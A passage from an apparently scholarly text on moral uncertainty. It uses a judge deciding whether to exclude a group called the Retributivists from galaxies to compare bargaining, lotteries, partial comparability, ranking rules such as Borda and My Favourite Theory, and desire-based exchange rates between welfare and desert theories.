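Proportional division gives the Retributivists 2% of the galaxies, which on the catastrophe theory is as bad as giving them everything. The catastrophe advocate gets the other four-fifths of the tenth being divided but gains nothing from it. Without lotteries, the two advocates cannot bargain, because only complete exclusion would help the catastrophe advocate, and that would leave the desert advocate with nothing.

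A lottery can do better than proportional division on both theories. Suppose the Retributivists get the whole tenth with probability q and nothing otherwise. The gain over proportional division is then 1 − q on the catastrophe theory and q − 0.2 on the desert theory. Nash's original formula maximises (1 − q)(q − 0.2), which gives q = 0.6. A judge who is 80% sure that any grant is a catastrophe would therefore give the Retributivists a 60% chance of everything they asked for. In general, if the judge's credence in the catastrophe theory is p, then q is 1 − p/2, so the Retributivists' chance stays above one-half unless the judge is certain of that theory.

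| Default | Weights in the formula | Chance of the whole tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | Equal | 60% |
| Proportional division | Credences | 36% |
| Worst score on each theory | Credences | 20% |

Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse would change none of these figures.

Kaczmarek and colleagues could answer that this is a choice between separate options, not a division of resources. They discuss a flood that threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, where splitting the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals. For such choices, they propose a lottery in which each advocate's chance of deciding equals the credence in their theory, which would give the Retributivists a 20% chance. They disagree among themselves about whether anyone should act on such a lottery. Their alternative is to take the likeliest outcome, which means excluding whenever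 p exceeds one-half, as if r were 1.

The two theories differ, however, on whether the tenth is divisible. On the desert theory, half of it is half as good as the whole, but on the catastrophe theory, half is as bad as the whole. The judge has to decide which description to use, and that decision moves the Retributivists' chance between 20% and 60%.

The catastrophe advocate might still secure complete exclusion by offering something in return. Lloyd gives an example in which two advocates each control 50 units of a resource and have a 20% chance of receiving 50 more each. On one theory, some uses of the later units would be disastrous. That theory's advocate spends all 50 present units as the other wishes, and in return the other promises to divert about 25 of their later units to something harmless. The catastrophe advocate could likewise offer to spend the fund on catching fugitives if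 the desert advocate gave up the Retributivists' 2% of the galaxies. If the fund was worth more than that share on the desert theory, the advocates would agree to exclude the Retributivists completely. If the judge controlled no fund, they could not make this trade.

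## What can be decided with partial comparisons, or with none?

A judge who cannot give an exact exchange rate between welfare and desert may still be sure that some rates are absurd. Economists face the same problem when they compare different people's welfare. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that they had concentrated on full comparability and none, although people often make judgments that need something in between. For example, we can be confident that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained, without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with their suffering. The method is to allow a range of exchange rates and rank one option above another only if it is better at every rate in the range. Sen was comparing welfare between people, so applying the method to moral theories extends it.

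### A band instead of a threshold

Suppose wrongful exclusion loses 1 unit on the desert theory and wrongful inclusion loses 1 unit on the welfare theory. The judge thinks a desert unit is worth between 0.2 and 5 welfare units, but cannot be more precise. Then r is between 0.2 and 5, and the threshold is between 17% (0.2/1.2) and 83% (5/6). If the judge's credence that the system is abhorrent is above 83%, exclusion has the lower expected loss for every r in the range. If it is below 17%, inclusion does. Between 17% and 83%, the better choice depends on r, so the partial comparison does not settle it.

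| Value of a desert unit in welfare units | Include when p is below | Exclude when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1/5 to 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 1/10 to 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 1/100 to 100 | 1% | 99% |

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that comparisons between people can be useful without being very precise. The same is true of comparisons between theories when the judge's credence is close to 0 or 1. A judge who is 99.5% confident that a system is abhorrent should exclude it, even if the rate could be a hundred times too high or too low.

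Often only one end of the range matters. In the original table, the losses were 60 on the desert theory and 30 on the welfare theory, and p was 0.8. Exclusion has the lower expected loss as long as a desert unit is worth less than 2 welfare units. A judge who is confident of that can exclude the Retributivists without deciding how little a desert unit might be worth.

The range can also reflect doubt about the method of comparison. When the view bounded only above condemned the Pioneers, the six scales gave thresholds between 0.01% and 50%. A judge who thought one of those scales was right, but didn't know which, could exclude the Pioneers at any credence above 50%.

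Being undecided is different from judging that the options are equally good. If the options were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the judge's credence is 0.5, a desert unit is worth between 0.2 and 5 welfare units, and the Retributivists scale back their plans so that the welfare loss falls from 1 to 0.9. The threshold is now between 18% and 85%, a range that includes the judge's credence, so the judge is still undecided.

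The judge then needs another way to decide, such as a default. A judge who excludes whenever the comparison is inconclusive has a threshold of 17%, as if r were 0.2, while one who includes in those cases has a threshold of 83%, as if r were 5. The default matters only in the band between these thresholds, whereas in bargaining a default could settle an all-or-nothing claim at any credence short of certainty.

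A compromise can sometimes make a default unnecessary. Denial, the conditional grant and the full grant scored 50, 47 and 20 on the welfare theory and 30, 50 and 90 on the desert theory. Suppose p is 0.8 and a desert unit is worth between 1 and 2.5 welfare units.

| Value of a desert unit | Deny | Conditional grant | Full grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 47.6 | 34 |
| 2.5 | 55 | 62.6 | 61 |

The judge cannot rank denial against the full grant, because each is better at one end of the range. But the conditional grant is better than both at each end, and therefore at every rate in between.

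### When incomparability spreads

So far, each theory has had an exact measure of its own losses, but many theories leave some comparisons unsettled. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a philosopher. On some theories, becoming an outstanding clarinettist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but if both careers would be excellent, neither is better and they are not equally good. This is called mild incomparability. One response is to fill the gaps in every way that fits the theory's existing comparisons. Each result is called a coherent completion of the theory, and one option ranks above another only if it has the higher expected choiceworthiness on every completion. The judge again gets a band, because the completions differ.

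On a theory with radical incomparability, a gain in one value never outweighs, equals or falls short of a loss in another. A theory might treat welfare and desert this way. Granting the Retributivists their tenth would then be neither better than refusing it, nor worse, nor equally good. The theory's completions have no limit, so the band can cover every credence.

The book gives an example in which someone can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. They are 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, and their other 0.01% of credence is in a theory on which there is no fact about how different people's wellbeing compares. On utilitarianism, saving the lives scores 1,000,000 and preventing the headache scores 1. The other theory can be completed by filling in the missing comparisons, and on one completion preventing the headache scores a trillion and saving the lives scores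 1. Preventing the headache then has an expected score of about 100 million, against about 1 million for saving the lives. Other completions reverse the result, so neither option ranks above the other.

MacAskill calls this problem infectious incomparability. It also arises from nihilism, the view that no option is better than, worse than or equal to any other. Since hardly anyone can rule out all such theories, MacAskill finds the problem "pretty terrifying".

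Jacob Ross argued that nihilism can be ignored because it gives no reason to prefer anything. His argument relies on the principle that one should choose one option over another if some theories favour the first and none favour the second. MacAskill tests this principle on someone with 99% credence in a theory that compares two populations only if they contain the same people, and 1% in an egalitarian theory that compares all populations. Populations A and C contain the same people, and B contains different ones. The egalitarian theory ranks A above B and B above C. The other theory ranks C above A, with 100 times as much at stake, and does not compare either with B. Ross's principle therefore favours A over B and B over C. Yet C seems clearly better than A, because the theory that favours C is far more credible and has far more at stake. The principle thus leads either to a cycle or to the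 wrong choice between A and C.

A similar mistake is possible when comparing people's lives. Suppose Abraham lives for four periods, with wellbeing of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Bethenel's life starts one period later and lasts five periods, with wellbeing of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Abraham is better off whenever both are alive, but Bethenel has the better life.

MacAskill's own solution in 2014 was to fill the gaps in each theory before combining them. If a theory leaves two options incomparable, choosing either is rational by its standards, so the theory is treated as indifferent between them. Someone with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in nihilism should then save a billion lives if they can. A theory on which welfare and desert are incomparable would have no effect on whether to exclude the Retributivists. But if the judge had 98% credence in that theory, the theories with the other 2% would decide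 whether to exclude them. MacAskill accepts that the solution also allows recommendations to go in a circle when the available options change.

The book instead equalises the variance of utilitarianism and each completion of the incomparabilist theory. Even an extreme completion then has only the influence that a credence of 0.01% gives it, and saving the hundred lives ranks first on every completion. For the Retributivists, suppose the judge has 10% credence in a theory with radical incomparability, divides the rest between welfare and desert, and equalises variance within the two-way choice, so that every loss counts as 1. The judge should exclude if credence in the welfare theory is above 50%, and include if it is below 40%, because credence in the desert theory is then above 50%. Between 40% and 50%, the choice is open. This method keeps the incomparability from spreading, but the judge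 has to accept that each theory has the same amount at stake.

### Rules that use only rankings

Some rules need no exchange rate. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, discusses three of them. My Favourite Theory, Gracely's rule, follows the most credible theory. My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be right. The third is the Borda rule. In Gustafsson's version, an option's score under each theory is the number of available options it beats minus the number that beat it. The judge multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and chooses the option with the highest total.

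With two theories and a choice between exclusion and inclusion, all three rules exclude when p exceeds 50%. On the Borda rule, exclusion scores 1 on the welfare theory and −1 on the desert theory. Its total is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and inclusion's is 1 − 2p. The sizes of the losses don't affect the verdict of any of these rules. Defenders of the rules can reply, as defenders of narrow normalisation do, that there is no fact about which of two incomparable theories has more at stake.

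With more options, the Borda rule uses the number of options between two others as a rough measure of the distance between them, so adding options can change the result. Suppose the Retributivists propose two crueller versions of their prisons. The desert theory ranks both above exclusion and below the original plan, and the welfare theory ranks both last. On the desert theory, the original plan scores 3 and exclusion −3. On the welfare theory, exclusion scores 3 and the original plan 1. Exclusion comes first only when 6p − 3 exceeds 3 − 2p, so the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, although nobody would choose either new plan.

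My Favourite Theory can go against most of the judge's credence, so it matters how one counts theories. Suppose a judge divided 0.8 credence in the welfare theory equally among five versions that differ over how much worse suffering becomes as it continues. Each version would have 0.16, and the desert theory, with 0.2, would become the favourite. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's principle treats two versions as one theory only if the judge is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree, so it would not merge these five. Gustafsson accepts results of this kind. If no version has much credence because each depends on an arbitrary detail, that may fairly count against all of them.

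### A series of choices that every theory ranks worse

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but now rejects it because of an argument that compares values only within each theory. To apply the argument to exclusion, suppose the judge has a credence of 0.5 in each of the welfare and desert theories, and knows that a philosopher has just published a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise the judge's credence in that theory to 0.6. If it supports the welfare theory, the judge will rule on the Retributivists. If it supports the desert theory, the judge will rule on the Pardoners, a group that would set every wrongdoer free.

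| Argument supports | Claim to rule on | Exclude: welfare, desert | Include: welfare, desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | Retributivists | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Desert theory | Pardoners | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

In either ruling, the theory with 0.6 credence ranks exclusion first, so all three rules exclude the group. Variance normalisation over the available options also excludes the group, because with only two options it treats both theories' losses as equal.

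Now consider this policy before the judge reads the argument. If the welfare theory is true, the judge's credences imply a 60% chance that the argument supports it. On the welfare theory, excluding whichever group comes up therefore has an expected score of

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4,

and including it scores 4. The calculation for the desert theory is the same. The rules lead the judge to exclude in both cases, although each theory ranks this policy below including in both cases. In general, if the new argument raises the favoured theory's credence by ε, exclusion scores 3 + 4ε, which is below 4 whenever ε is less than 1/4.

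Gustafsson also gives a version in which chance decides which group comes up, whatever the argument supports, because it may seem contrived for the argument to determine this. Excluding a group scores 7 on the theory that favours exclusion and 1 on the other, and including it scores 6 on both. Following the more credible theory each time has an expected score of 5 + 3ε on either theory, which is 5.3 when ε is 0.1, while always including scores 6.

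One reply is to make a plan at the start and keep to it. Before the judge hears the argument, the welfare theory favours excluding the Retributivists and including the Pardoners, and the desert theory favours the reverse. Neither theory recommends excluding both, so a judge who stuck to one theory's plan would not end up doing so. Gustafsson objects that this judge would have to ignore new moral evidence, and that the moment of planning has no more authority than later moments.

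Another reply is to apply the Borda rule or a normalisation to all the plans available at the start, not just to the options in each ruling. Normalising the range over these plans leads the judge to include both groups. But whether to exclude the Retributivists would then depend on what the judge could have done about the Pardoners, even after it was certain that the Pardoners' claim would never come up. Comparing all possible options would avoid this dependence, but Borda scores are undefined when there are infinitely many options, and under total utilitarianism no option is best, so the range can't be set.

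Excluding still scores worse than 4 without the assumption that the new argument is more likely to support the true theory. If the argument were equally likely to support either theory, excluding would score 3 instead of 3.4. But Gustafsson rejects this way of calculating because in other cases it would rule out maximising expected value even when the theories share a scale.

Maximising expected value at any fixed exchange rate avoids the trap. Let a desert unit be worth k welfare units. At a credence of 0.6, the judge should exclude the Retributivists only if k is below 0.5, and the Pardoners only if k is above 2, so no single rate leads the judge to exclude both. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value may be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, provided that it stays the same. Variance voting with weights from a fixed prior also keeps the rate the same,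 but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what one should do now depends on credences one had in the past. The remaining way to avoid the trap is to hold that a rational person is certain of one moral theory, but this does not help a judge who does not know which theory is true.

The argument also applies to partial comparisons if a default settles the undecided cases. Suppose k could be anywhere between 0.2 and 5. At a credence of 0.6, the judge is then undecided about both groups, so a default of exclusion would exclude both. A default of inclusion would fail in the mirror-image case. To avoid such failures in every case, the judge has to pick one rate from the range and keep to it. That rate gives an r for each ruling, but nothing about the theories shows that it is the right rate.

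### Using the judge's own scale

If the theories do not determine a rate, the judge's own attitudes might. Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) proposes assigning credences directly to the value of each option, but this works only if the judge already has a scale that covers both welfare and desert.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that replacing uncertainty between theories with uncertainty between value functions does not by itself provide a common scale. In Aboodi's example, someone deciding whether to eat fish is torn between the views of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The person finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising one function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximising another. The person is now uncertain between two functions instead of two theories, but has no reason to think that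 a point on one function is worth the same as a point on the other.

Carr's proposal works better for Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, and scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Missing the meal seems equally frustrating either way, so avoiding the fish still scores −1, but eating it now scores −6. With equal credence in each assumption, eating has an expected score of −2.5 and avoiding has −1. Wrongly avoiding the fish loses 2 and wrongly eating it loses 5, so the cost ratio r is 0.4. Inti should therefore avoid the fish if her credence that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering exceeds about 29%.

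Aboodi thinks Inti can justify this comparison because she built both hypotheses herself, using the same unit for both. Calling them theories would make no difference. A judge who is drawn to both welfare and desert could do the same, perhaps by treating the rescue of an innocent settlement as equally valuable on both assumptions. A judge whose uncertainty comes from reading defenders of each theory would be in the same position as the reader of Ross and Singer. So only some judges can supply the scale that Carr's proposal needs.

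In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes that the judge rate each option by how much they desire it, supposing a given theory is true. Decision theory normally starts from what a person wants, but maximising expected choiceworthiness uses only the values that theories assign.

Makins's example of the usual approach is a lottery winner who has 40% credence in a utilitarian theory and 60% in one that gives priority to family. Giving the money to a malaria charity scores 1,000 on the utilitarian theory and 40 on the other. Giving it to relatives scores 10 and 60. The charity has the higher expected score, 424 to 40, mostly because of the 1,000, and nothing in the theories shows that this number belongs on the same scale as the 60. If the winner instead scores each gift by how much they would want to make it, supposing each theory in turn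 is true, all four numbers describe one person's desires. Scoring by desire also works for moral codes that assign no values. For example, someone can have a stronger or weaker desire to keep the Sabbath, supposing that the Ten Commandments are binding, even though the Commandments don't assign a number to keeping it.

Suppose that, if the welfare theory is true, the judge's desire to refuse the Retributivists is 10 points stronger than the desire to admit them. If the desert theory is true, the desire to admit them is 6 points stronger. Then r is 6/10 = 0.6, and the threshold is 38%. Multiplying the desert theory's own scores by a million would not change r or the threshold. A theory on which exclusion is as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives would dominate the decision only if the judge's desires were correspondingly strong.

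The common unit now comes from the judge's desires, which the judge still has to measure. Votes alone would not reveal them, just as they could not reveal an exchange rate. The ratio r now compares how much the judge would mind each error, so a judge who cares little about justice will have a low r even if refusing the Retributivists is a grave wrong under the desert theory.

Makins also thinks a rational choice should balance moral commitments against other concerns, including self-interest. This is reasonable for a lottery winner, who is giving away their own money, but the judge may belong to a group that would inherit the Retributivists' galaxies. If wanting those galaxies adds 2 points to the judge's desire for exclusion whichever theory is true, r falls to (6 − 2)/(10 + 2), or 0.33, and the threshold falls from 38% to 25%. An assembly would also have to compare its members' desires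 with one another, which Sen thought people could do only in part.
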